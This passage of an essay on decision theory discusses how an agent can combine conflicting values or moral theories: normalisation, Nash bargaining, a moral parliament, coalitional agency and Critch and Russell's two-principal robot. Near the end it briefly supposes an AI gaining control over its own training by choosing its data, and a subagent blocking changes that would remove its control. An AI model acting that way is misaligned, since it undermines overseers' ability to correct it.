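A different problem with equal range is that a theory with very low credence can decide the choice. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family of four by lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist scale as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian scale. Saving her family moves the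 utilitarian score by only about four parts in twenty billion, so she would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million. Equal variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because almost every option is near the top or bottom of that theory's scale, which gives it a large variance for its range.

They also give two formal arguments. With only two options, each theory can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its scores for those options. A theory on the diagonal scores both options equally, so it has no influence on the choice, and a theory's influence grows with its distance from the diagonal. For any number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so giving theories equal influence means giving their scores equal variance.

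This result depends on measuring straight-line distance. If the agent instead adds up the differences along each axis, it gets the method based on the median, and if it counts only the largest difference, it gets equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, though it treats all directions alike.

Their other argument borrows from the theory of voting power. Suppose the agent starts with no idea how its credence will be divided among theories, and its credence in one theory then rises very slightly. The chance that this changes its choice between options A and B is proportional to the gap between that theory's scores for A and B. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, the agent should equalise the mean difference across theories. The gap also measures how much better the changed decision is by that theory's own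 standard, so the expected gain is proportional to the square of the gap. The average squared gap between two options is twice the variance, so equalising expected gains means equalising variance.

It seems right to include the size of the gain, because a utilitarian cares much less about getting its way on a pinprick than on a million deaths.

The argument still assumes ignorance that few real agents have. The agent must have the same expectations about every option, and an option's chance of being available can't depend on which others are available.

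Another objection to the principle of equal say is that ignoring a theory wrongs nobody. If a theory holds that little is at stake, the agent should arguably represent it that way. The three authors disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They still recommend it to an agent that doesn't want a tiny credence in an extreme theory to decide everything, or that thinks there is no true comparison to find.

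When the value functions belong to people, fairness matters, but giving each function equal variance may not ensure it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues that this method can leave one party expecting to lose from a compromise. Nash bargaining, which the next section covers, starts from what each party would get without a deal and needs no common unit.

Stuart Armstrong worked on the same project and was less convinced by variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he shows that it depends on how the agent counts its options. With the three road options, equal variance puts closing just ahead of opening, at 2.43 to 2.42. If the agent lists opening twice, once with a green sign and once with a blue one, opening moves ahead, at 2.45 to 2.36. The toll still ranks first, but the other two have switched places even though the sign's color affects neither value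 function. Equal range avoids this problem because listing an option twice doesn't change the range of either value function.

Irrelevant facts about the world cause similar trouble. Suppose the agent will learn before it acts whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. It could treat these as two situations and choose a policy for each, although every value function scores them identically. If the two are equally likely, their ranges add up to the original range, but the variance halves, because many combinations of policies pair a good choice in one situation with a bad choice in the other. Splitting some situations and not others can therefore change how the value functions compare when variance sets the scale.

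Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by probability instead of counting them. This deals with the two signs if they together have the probability that opening had before, but the scale then depends on the agent's probabilities. Armstrong found that equal range had the best formal properties of the methods he compared, but he was uneasy about it because it is unclear why the worst possible outcome should matter, and giving it weight might invite extortion. He was most drawn to max-mean, which measures how much the best policy improves on a random one.

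### When options come and go

The motorway is as good for people as opening the existing road and much worse for wildlife, so the agent will never choose it. But adding it to the list widens the wildlife range from 10 to 30. With equal ranges, the total for opening the road becomes 1.67 and the total for the toll 1.49, so the agent opens the road. It also switches to opening under the other five methods in the table, because they all put the rate above 2. If the developer withdraws the motorway, the agent goes back to the toll. Anyone who wants the road open can therefore change the agent's decision by proposing a motorway that it would never choose.

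In 1951, Kenneth Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this kind of reason, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. They measure the range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal options and lotteries. The motorway isn't on the frontier, so it no longer affects the range. But a slightly better motorway that scored (−20, 9) would be on it. The rate would then be 30/9, or about 3.3, and the agent would again choose to open the road.

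*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) proves that any rule that maximises expected utility, respects unanimity and treats the value functions impartially must depend on which other options are available, on how the value functions score unavailable options, or on both. If the agent lets an available option affect how it ranks the others only when some value function scores that option outside the range of the others, it has to equalise the value functions' ranges over the available options. If it instead makes this exception for unavailable options, it has to equalise ranges over all possible options. The proofs assume a large enough set of possible options.

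The road example shows why impartiality leads to equal ranges. Closing the road is best for wildlife and worst for people, and opening it is the reverse. An impartial rule based only on these options has no grounds for favouring either, so it must count 10 wildlife points as equal to 8 points for people. Adding the toll doesn't change this, because it lies between them on both scores. Adding the motorway does, because no lottery over the other options is as bad for wildlife.

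Considering unavailable options can help an agent compare values. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example in which four children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, but a fifth child would die under the first plan. If the agent equalises ranges over these two plans alone, the four extra toys outweigh the fifth child's life by four to one. If it also considers possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one more toy counts for very little, and the agent chooses the plan under which the fifth child lives.

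Rescaling at every choice can also produce cycles. With only two options, every theory that isn't indifferent ranks one above the other, so all these methods pick the option with more credence behind it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example of such a cycle with three theories.

| Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | C | B | A |
| 0.3 | A | C | B |
| 0.3 | B | A | C |

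The agent chooses B over A and C over B, each with 0.7 of its credence in favour, but it chooses A over C with 0.6 in favour. These choices form a cycle, which leaves the agent open to the same kind of money pump as the academic who kept paying the dean to change her contract. If the agent gave each theory's first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points, weighted them by credence, and kept the same points for every choice, C would total 1.1, B 1.0 and A 0.9, and there would be no cycle.

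An agent that foresees such reversals has reason to freeze its scale. Suppose it equalises the ranges on Monday, when there are three options, and the developer proposes the motorway on Tuesday. On Monday's scale, a successor that rescales and opens the road scores 1, while one that keeps the scale and charges the toll scores 1.225. So the agent does better to keep dividing wildlife scores by 10 and people scores by 8. This is equivalent to fixing the weights at about 0.44 for wildlife and 0.56 for people, so the earlier argument for keeping fixed weights applies.

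*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* leads to the same conclusion. An agent that rescales at every choice responds only to the lotteries on offer, so it is a consequentialist in that essay's sense. But no single utility function fits both charging the toll on Monday and opening the road on Tuesday, so the agent can't be reflectively stable.

Freezing makes the starting date matter. An agent that first set its scale on Tuesday would divide wildlife scores by 30, equivalent to a weight of about 0.21, and would open the road. Each agent would keep its own weights, so one planning proposal would cause the two to disagree permanently.

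Deciding to freeze the scale can raise the same problem. If the agent already knows about the motorway on Monday and could build a successor that would choose it, the motorway is already one of the available outcomes. If the agent also rescaled when choosing a successor, it would use a wildlife range of 30 and freeze a scale that leads to the road being opened.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues in effect fix the scale as early as possible. They equalise the expected variance over all the sets of options the agent might ever face, using the credences it had before it saw any evidence. If it used its current credences, the scale would shift as it learned, and it might choose an option knowing that it would later wish it had chosen another. This is hard to apply because the agent has to know roughly where each option falls among all possible options. They accept this difficulty because they are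 describing what makes a choice correct, not a method for making it. An agent that has to write the scale into a successor can't set this difficulty aside as easily.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed making an extra dollar worth the same under every theory, so that remote possibilities wouldn't affect the scale. But if the agent keeps resetting this scale, a theory with diminishing returns may lose all its funding. As the agent spends less on that theory, an extra dollar becomes more valuable under it. The agent then has to scale the theory down to keep the value of a dollar equal, so it spends even less. The commenter also suggested dividing resources between theories for now and postponing most of the aggregation until the agent understands it better. This avoids committing to a bad scale too early, but the agent will have to make some decisions before then that can't be divided.

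### Where else a scale could come from

Normalisation constructs a common scale from the value functions themselves, but a common scale may already exist. Harsanyi thought he could compare how much he would benefit from a new car with how much a friend would benefit from a new sailboat by imagining that he had taken up sailing and had the friend's skill. Two moral theories might likewise assign the same stakes to some uncontroversial decision, which would fix the ratio between their units for every other decision.

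If there is such a scale, the exchange rate is a fact for the agent to estimate, and a proposal to build a motorway doesn't change it. Equalising ranges or variances could then distort the true comparison. But an agent that is unsure of the rate can't just average its estimates, because the result depends on which unit it uses. Suppose it thinks a point for people is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 wildlife points. The average is 2.5, which favours opening the road. Using the other unit, a wildlife point is worth 1 or 0.25 points for people, which averages 0.625. A point for people is then worth 1.6 wildlife points, which favours the toll. To avoid this conflict, the agent has to estimate the size of both units on the independent scale.

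In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome suggests that saying one quantity of wellbeing is greater than another means that it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. On this view, someone who judges that a gain for commuters outweighs a loss for an ecologist has thereby judged that the gain is larger.

Broome applies the same idea to risk within one life. If a middling outcome for certain is better for someone than an even chance of a good or a bad one, the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain, so one might conclude that the loss is larger. He calls this argument weak on its own, since the gamble may be worse simply because risk is bad. But he thinks Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it, because the same utilities then determine how to weigh benefits both within a life and between people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark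 debate on utilitarianism*, similarly denies that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning independent of such a theory. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, defends the related view that comparisons between moral theories don't hold independently.

An agent that accepts Broome's view has to begin with judgements about particular trade-offs. For example, if it judges the toll and opening the road to be equally good, it has set the rate at 2. It can then use that rate for other decisions, and new options won't change the rate unless they lead the agent to reconsider its judgement. But if the agent doesn't know which trade-off to accept, it can't find out by looking up the sizes of the benefits.

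*Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* argues that a weighted sum doesn't require comparing different people's well-being, because the weights can carry units. A price works the same way. At three euros per kilogram, a shopper can work out a bill without assuming that euros and kilograms measure the same thing, and the bill doesn't change if the shop quotes the price per gram. Likewise, multiplying the people scores by ten needn't change what the agent does if their weight is divided by ten, but the agent still has to choose the weights.

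There may also be no way to compare the values. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making someone a dictator. Sen showed that this remains true when the rule can use each person's utilities but can't compare them between people, as Blackorby and Bossert explain in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*. According to Pivato's *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2009), all Pareto-optimal outcomes are equally desirable in models without any comparisons. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the toll to closing or opening the road.

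Pivato proposes a compromise in which values can be compared, but only approximately. If the agent knows that a point for people is worth between 1 and 1.8 wildlife points, it can charge the toll, which is best at every rate in that interval. If it knows only that the rate is between 0.5 and 2.5, no option is best throughout, because closing is best at one end and opening at the other. It can then adopt equal range or equal variance as a convention and keep it fixed, without claiming that it reflects a true comparison. Otherwise it has to act without a common scale, which a later section discusses.

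## Setting the weights by bargaining or voting

An agent with no common scale for its values can still ask what deal advocates for those values would make. Suppose one advocate in the road choice cares only about the wildlife score and the other only about the people score. Neither can decide alone, and if they don't agree, the road will fall into ruin, which scores 0 on both standards. In bargaining theory, the outcome when there is no deal is called the disagreement point.

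In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the highest product of gains over the disagreement point. If the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), the advocates should maximise

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), closing the road and opening it each have a product of 0, and the toll has a product of 30. The advocates can also agree to a lottery and use its expected scores, but no lottery has a higher product than the toll. For example, a coin toss between closing the road and charging the toll has expected scores of 8 and 2.5, for a product of 20. The advocates therefore agree on the toll.

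### Why the product

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that single out Nash's solution.

- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of either party's scores makes no difference to the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get identical scores.
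- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

The road choice shows how these conditions lead to the product. Scale invariance means we can divide the wildlife scores by 6 and the people scores by 5. The toll now scores (1, 1), closing scores about (1.67, 0) and opening scores (0, 1.6), so no option totals more than 2. We then add every other pair of non-negative scores totaling at most 2. This larger set stays the same if the two parties swap scores, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality they must choose (1, 1). Removing the added options can't change that choice, because the parties didn't choose any of them, so the toll is also the solution to the original problem.

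Because of scale invariance, the advocates never have to compare a wildlife point with a people point. Multiplying the people scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the toll still has the highest product.

The bargain still implies weights for wildlife and people. On the earlier graph of expected scores, the points with a product of 30 form a curve that touches the triangle of lotteries only at the toll. Along the tangent to the curve at that point, the weighted sum of the scores is constant if wildlife has a weight of 5/11 and people have a weight of 6/11. In general, each value's weight is inversely proportional to its gain, so the ratio here is 1/6 to 1/5. But an agent that adds the weighted scores will charge the toll with any wildlife weight from 1/3 to 5/9, so the bargain determines the option more precisely than it determines the weights.

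### What happens without a deal

Now suppose that if the advocates fail to agree, there is an even chance that a court will close the road. Otherwise it falls into ruin as before. The disagreement point moves to (5, 0). The toll's product falls to 1 × 5 = 5, because wildlife gains one point from it. The best deal is a lottery with a 3/8 chance of closing the road and a 5/8 chance of the toll. Its expected scores are 7.5 and 3.125, so the product of the gains is 2.5 × 3.125, or about 7.8. The tangent there gives wildlife a weight of 5/9, the weight at which closing the road and the toll tie. The wildlife advocate does better than before because she has less to lose from deadlock.

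The choice of disagreement point matters a lot, and it is awkward when the parties are moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, so there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They suggest several candidates. One gives each theory its worst available score, and another gives each theory a chance of dictating the decision equal to the agent's credence in it. The disagreement point could also be external, such as what happens if the agent does nothing.

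The table shows how some of these would work for the road, with equal bargaining power.

| If there is no deal | Disagreement point | Nash solution | Wildlife weight from the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score of each value | (0, 0) | Toll | 5/11 |
| Coin toss over who decides | (5, 4) | Toll | 1/2 |
| Even chance of a court closing the road | (5, 0) | 3/8 closing, 5/8 toll | 5/9 |
| Worst scores after someone proposes the motorway | (−20, 0) | Open the road | 2/7 |

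The last row again includes the motorway that scored (−20, 8), which disrupted every method of normalisation. It also disrupts bargaining if the disagreement point uses the worst score on the whole list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using the worst scores on the Pareto frontier instead, but add that an agent could protect normalisation in the same way, so this gives bargaining no clear advantage. Even with this change, a motorway that scored (−20, 9) would disrupt both bargaining and normalisation, unless the disagreement point came from something other than the list of options.

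Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a disagreement point based on ownership. Each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory, and without a deal each spends its share as it likes. In one of their examples, a donor named Jane is torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If each representative spent half of her savings, one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the two would cancel out. Buying malaria nets is also good on both theories, though less good than the top cause on each. If spending all the money on nets scores 3 on each theory, both representatives gain 3 by agreeing to buy only nets, and this is the Nash solution. When there is nothing to gain from trade, each representative spends its own share, which matches many people's intuition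 that an undecided donor should split her money.

For moral theories, credence should also affect bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in it, pᵢ, before multiplying:

(U₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (U₂ − d₂)^p₂

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), an agent would still charge the toll if it gave the wildlife theory 40 per cent credence, or any credence from 3/8 to 3/5. Splitting one theory into two identical copies makes no difference, because the exponents of the copies add up to the exponent of the original. If the agent instead followed whichever theory it found most likely, a theory could lose just because someone had divided it into variants.

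Multiplying all of a theory's stakes by a million also doesn't increase its influence, since scale invariance cancels the change. This makes it harder for an extreme theory with a tiny credence to dominate the decision, but the protection depends on the disagreement point. Suppose the only options are closing and opening the road, the agent gives the wildlife theory 1 per cent credence, and deadlock scores 0 for wildlife and −800 for people. The Nash solution is then to close the road for certain, even though 99 per cent of the agent's credence favours opening it, because deadlock is so bad for people.

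### One bargain or many

The advocates could meet once and agree on a policy for every situation the agent might face, or they could meet again before each decision. Only the first arrangement gives the agent fixed weights.

Every policy has an expected wildlife score and an expected people score. The agent can choose between policies at random, so these pairs of scores fill a convex region, like the triangle for the single road. A Nash solution lies on the region's edge, where a straight line touches it, and that line gives a set of weights. The agreed policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. If several policies tie, as closing and the toll do at a weight of 5/9, the agent also has to record which lottery the advocates agreed on, or run it before building its successor. It can then pass on the weights, and the argument for keeping fixed weights applies to them.

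If the advocates meet before each decision, the weights change when the disagreement point changes. Suppose they agree on the toll on Monday, when deadlock means ruin, and the court announces its plan on Tuesday. A successor that bargained afresh would switch to the lottery between closing and the toll. Under Monday's weights of 5/11 and 6/11, that lottery is worth 5.11 and the toll is worth 5.45, so on Monday the agent has reason not to build such a successor. The wildlife advocate also has reason to spend effort persuading the court, even if that effort benefits nobody except through its influence on the talks.

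Bargaining over each decision separately can be worse for both sides than bargaining over them together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Her scores for the four combinations, with utilitarianism's score first, are as follows.

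| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If she takes the decisions together, each theory's representative concedes the decision that matters less to it. If the disagreement point is the worst scores on the Pareto frontier, she lets two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 by both theories. If she takes the decisions separately, neither representative has anything to trade. The Nash solution is then to toss a coin for each decision, which has an expected score of 0 by both theories.

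Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem, because nobody can bargain over a whole lifetime of decisions at once and any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. Adding scores with fixed weights avoids this problem if the theories agree that the decisions are separable. In an earlier version of their paper, they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of maximising an expected score. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the version published in 2024 held that bargaining was neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

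Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both her choices together, so she should, but no human can settle on a plan for every contingency in the rest of her life. This seems a reasonable limit for people. An agent that writes its successor's policy can decide on far more at once, so by the same principle it should come much closer to a single bargain, and therefore to fixed weights.

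### A parliament of values

Advocates can also reach a decision by voting. Bostrom (2009) proposed the moral parliament, calling it a metaphor that seemed "to get things roughly right", and Newberry and Ord later specified some of its rules. Delegates hold seats in proportion to the agent's credences. They can trade votes and propose new options before each casts one vote. An option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

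The random draw gives delegates a reason to compromise. Suppose wildlife has 40 delegates and people have 60. Under majority rule, the delegates for people would open the road and ignore the others. Under the random draw, if all delegates vote for their favourites, the road has a 40 per cent chance of closing and a 60 per cent chance of opening, so the expected scores are 4 for wildlife and 4.8 for people. The toll scores 6 for wildlife and 5 for people, so both groups do better if everyone votes for it. This is true whenever wildlife has between 37.5 and 60 per cent of the seats, and the weighted Nash product selects the toll over the same range of credences.

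Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira's choice of dinner. She gives 40 per cent credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie. She gives 30 per cent to one that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts both, and 20 per cent to one that forbids only pork. If she followed the theory she finds most credible, she would eat the pie. If she chose the option most likely to be permissible, she would eat linguine with clams, which is allowed by theories that together have half her credence. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose lentil curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, a few strongly oppose the clams, and none strongly opposes the curry.

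A random ballot can also produce a result that almost nobody wants. One proposed solution is to let the delegates believe that a random ballot will decide, so that they still compromise, and then choose the option with the most votes. Real members of parliament would eventually notice the trick, but the agent can stipulate that its imaginary delegates don't. This works as long as the delegates are imaginary. If they are parts of an agent that can inspect its own design, they will find out how it counts the votes, and the majority will no longer have a reason to bargain.

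Newberry and Ord also consider it an advantage that the parliament can choose compromises that no weighted sum would. For example, if the toll scored only (4, 3), an agent that added weighted scores would never charge it, whatever the weights. But a coin toss between closing and opening has expected scores of 5 and 4, so both delegates would prefer it to the toll if they care about expected scores. Being able to choose the toll is therefore an advantage only if there is something wrong with deciding by coin toss.

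The parliament also has to decide how much to put to a single vote. Like Jenny's separate bargains, separate votes can produce a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than another available series. They can also form a cycle, as the normalised scores did when three theories ranked three options differently. Putting everything into one vote removes both problems, but then the agent can hardly work out what its parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord suggest leaving the matter to common sense.

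Another weakness is that delegates in a random ballot can win more concessions by threatening to vote for an extreme option. Suppose the 60 delegates for people announce that they will vote for the motorway, which scores (−20, 8), unless the wildlife delegates agree to open the road. They lose nothing by this, because the motorway is as good for people as opening the road. But the threat lowers the expected wildlife score without a deal from 4 to −8. The wildlife delegates would now agree to open the road, which scores 0 for wildlife, even though the toll was better for both groups than the original ballot.

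Nash bargaining is vulnerable in the same way if a party can affect the disagreement point. Suppose the wildlife advocate threatens to have the road dug up if the talks fail, an outcome that scores −1 for wildlife and −5 for people. The Nash solution moves from the toll to a lottery with a 1/8 chance of closing the road, and the expected wildlife score rises from 6 to 6.5. The threat helps her if the other side believes it, even though she would lose by carrying it out. An agent that sets its weights this way would then keep weights that reflect who made the better threat.

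### Deals made before the facts are known

Advocates can often make a better deal before they know what situation they are in. Suppose the agent is equally likely to manage a small forest, where 1 wildlife point is at stake, or a large one, where 100 are. In both forests 10 points are at stake for people, and the two values conflict completely. If a coin toss decides each case, the expected scores are 25.25 for wildlife and 5 for people.

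With the coin toss as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is for the advocate for people to decide in the small forest and have about a 25 per cent chance of deciding in the large one. Otherwise, the wildlife advocate decides. This raises the expected scores to about 37.6 and 6.2. If the agent then finds itself in the small forest, it will ignore wildlife completely, and the wildlife advocate will regret a deal that was good for her when she made it.

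Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, applied this reasoning to the moral parliament. "Astronomical waste" is the value lost when the resources of space go unused. Total utilitarians tend to think preventing this loss matters enormously. But our universe may have a finite capacity for computation, and other possible universes may have far more. If delegates had traded votes before knowing which kind of universe they were in, the utilitarians would have given up influence in small universes in exchange for influence in large ones. An agent that finds itself in a relatively small universe should then care less about astronomical waste than its credence in utilitarianism would suggest.

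Nobody made this deal. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a later essay by Dai, restates the argument as a reason for the utilitarian part of an agent to behave as if it had made the deal, and concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept it. It is hard to say whether a hypothetical deal can bind an agent's values. An agent that really does start out ignorant can avoid this question by writing the deal into its successor, but only before it learns which forest it has.

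The advocates in the example agree about how likely each forest is. Advocates who disagree about probabilities can also bet with each other, which the next section discusses.

### Coalitions that do not merge

All of these deals end with a policy or a set of weights, and the advocates then have no further role. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks it may be better for them to continue to have one. His view, which he calls coalitional agency, treats an agent as a group of cooperating and competing subagents, each of which may be made up of smaller ones.

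His main example concerns a cake. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value each extra slice as much as the last. Suppose they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the cake, and the smallest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. As in the earlier case of paperclips and staples, the merged agent couldn't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser of a toss would want to back out. Alice and Bob also couldn't add fairness between them as a further value.

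Ngo also objects that weights and scores have to come from somewhere. Usually the only way for Alice to find out what Bob wants is to ask him, and he may lie. In the road example, if the agent adds the reported scores, the wildlife advocate can get the road closed by claiming that closure is worth 12 instead of 10. In a Nash bargain with a disagreement point of (0, 0), she can claim that the toll is worth 4.5 to wildlife instead of 6. The solution then becomes a lottery with a 1/11 chance of closing the road, which is worth 6.36 by her true scores, slightly more than the toll. But if she claims that the toll is worth only 3, the parties will toss a coin between closing and opening the road, which is worth 5 to her, less than the toll.

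Ngo would rather have the parties adopt an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each party does best by following honestly. The best-known example is dividing a cake by having one person cut it and the other choose a piece. If Alice cuts, she will cut evenly because she expects Bob to take the larger piece, and neither has to report their utilities. For other decisions, Ngo suggests several simple procedures.

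- Each subagent has sole control over one type of decision.
- The agent picks a subagent at random for each decision.
- The subagents vote between two options.
- One subagent chooses which other subagent will decide.
- The agent uses different procedures for different types of decision.

He thinks these are sturdier than a weighted sum because they give each subagent control that extends to problems it hadn't foreseen. Realistic parties can't agree in advance on what to do in every future situation, but they can agree on who decides what, and a party that keeps some control has less to fear from a mistake in the original deal. So he proposes that they bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. He imagines that a more developed coalition might use a prediction market to settle disagreements about facts, auctions to choose plans, and votes to settle conflicts of value. He admits that such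 procedures are hard to design and reason about, and calls the theory vague and tentative.

One of several objections from commenters was that Alice and Bob don't act like people whose utility is linear in cake. If they did, they would happily gamble. Suppose there is an even chance that the available flour will make 12 cakes of the kind Alice likes or 10 of the kind Bob likes. Otherwise, it will make 10 of Alice's kind or 12 of Bob's. If they always split the flour, each expects 5.5 cakes. A merged agent with equal weights would give all the flour to whoever could get more cakes from it, so each would expect 6. And if extra cake became less valuable to them as they ate more, an agent maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would divide the cake between them anyway.

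Ngo agreed, but said that the arrangement fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each party has reason to lie about how hard it is to provide its cake, and a party that learns it will get nothing more has reason to break the deal. Outsiders can also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice's could divert Bob's money to Alice by offering the pair a discount on pies that only she may eat. Ngo regards these problems as evidence against the ideal of a single utility function, while his critics regard them as practical details.

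Another commenter argued that two merging agents should want a result on the Pareto frontier, and that the mergers that reach it are those that maximise a weighted sum. If the frontier is flat at the point they want, they toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become. The bargain with the disagreement point at (5, 0) is an example, because its outcome lies on the straight edge between closing and the toll.

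This is a strong objection if the parties share their beliefs and can foresee every decision. If a coalition then passed up gains available to all its members, they would all have reason to replace it with a maximiser. Ngo accepts a similar claim, that coalitions and ideal maximisers converge in the limit where an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess. Short of that limit, he wants a subagent to be able to say that it can't find the flaw in a clever plan but that its experience suggests the plan will fail. A coalition's stability therefore depends on how much its members can foresee. Members who know they have overlooked something may sensibly refuse to trade their vetoes for a fixed formula.

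A third objection was that a coalition might pick one of its members at random to lead it, and so become an ordinary maximiser of that member's utility. Ngo answered that choosing a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. He conceded that coalitions are unstable in roughly the way democracies can fall into dictatorship, but thought countries that become dictatorships tend to lose out to those that don't. The commenter doubted this pattern would last once AI could do most human work.

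Ngo's first answer holds for the road, where the toll gives scores of 6 and 5 and a random leader gives expected scores of 5 and 4. It fails for the plain cake, because giving the whole cake to one member at random gives each the same expected amount as cutting it in half. The better a coalition's compromises are, the more it loses by choosing a leader. The choice would also be hard to reverse, since a leader who judges the future by one utility function has no reason to bring the others back.

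### When a value can bargain

When Alice and Bob merge, or when an agent acts for an ecologist and a commuter, the parties can lie, make threats or break promises. The two columns in the road choice are numbers that the agent can read, so threats and broken promises don't arise, and misreporting is a problem only if someone else supplies the numbers. The hard cases are those in which parts of a single agent can influence what it does.

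*Coalitional agency*, an earlier essay by Ngo, lists the assumptions he needs about such parts. Each goal must act like a subagent that understands its situation and protects its own interests. Bargaining between the goals must be able to change how they develop. Outside rewards and pressures may alter the goals' bargaining positions but must not dominate the agent's behavior.

The essay calls the first assumption speculative, though it is hard to describe people's inner conflicts without something similar. The assumption is most plausible for a broad worldview and much less so for a simple routine, such as one that only has to pick up a cup within the next second and has no use for strategy. One objection to the second assumption is that training may change an AI's goals in ways those goals can't influence. The essay's answer is that an AI might gain some control by choosing the data it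 learns from or how it explores.

Agreements between parts also need something to make them binding. A later self may find an earlier self's promise foolish and burdensome, and no outside authority will enforce it. The essay suggests that an agent might keep such promises because, if it breaks those of its past self, it can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This reason is weaker for an agent that can edit its successor directly, since it can secure its own wishes without honouring those of its past self.

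A single agent may also be able to do without real parties. One of Ngo's commenters suggested that it could work out what a coalition would endorse and then do that. The agent could set its weights with the Nash product or an imaginary parliament, and it could exclude threats by fixing the disagreement point itself. If the wildlife column is only a set of scores, nobody will dig up the road when the talks fail, so the agent has no reason to make concessions to prevent it. But a part with real control over the agent's actions can carry out its threats, and it may also be able to block any change that would remove that control.

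## When value systems differ in beliefs or in patience

The argument for keeping fixed weights assumed that all the agent's value functions use the same probabilities. But value systems can also come with different beliefs about the facts. If they do, an agent that adds their expected scores with fixed weights may judge that it would do better with weights that change.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob share a robot that will either cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

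If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so they both prefer this bet before they see the cake.

A robot with fixed weights won't carry out the bet. Once it has seen the cake, it compares the same three options whether the cake is red or green, because the colour doesn't change what a slice is worth to Alice or Bob. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake. If it is between 1/3 and 2/3, they get half each, and if it is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could let the colour break the tie. But Alice would never get more than half, so she would expect at most 20. The same is true for Bob when Alice's weight is 2/3. At least one of them therefore expects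 less than 27, whatever the fixed weights are.

### How the weights have to change

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, judging each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, if and only if it follows a certain rule. For some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the robot must always choose the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(U₂)

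E₁(U₁) is the utility Alice would expect from the action, given her own beliefs and everything the robot has seen. P₁(observations) is the probability Alice's original beliefs assigned to what the robot has seen. This probability is conditional on the robot's past actions, so neither person gains weight by predicting what the robot would do. The other two terms are the same quantities for Bob.

Suppose the weights start equal. When the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine times Bob's weight and needs only twice his weight to get the whole cake, so the robot gives it to her. The robot would carry out the same bet for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

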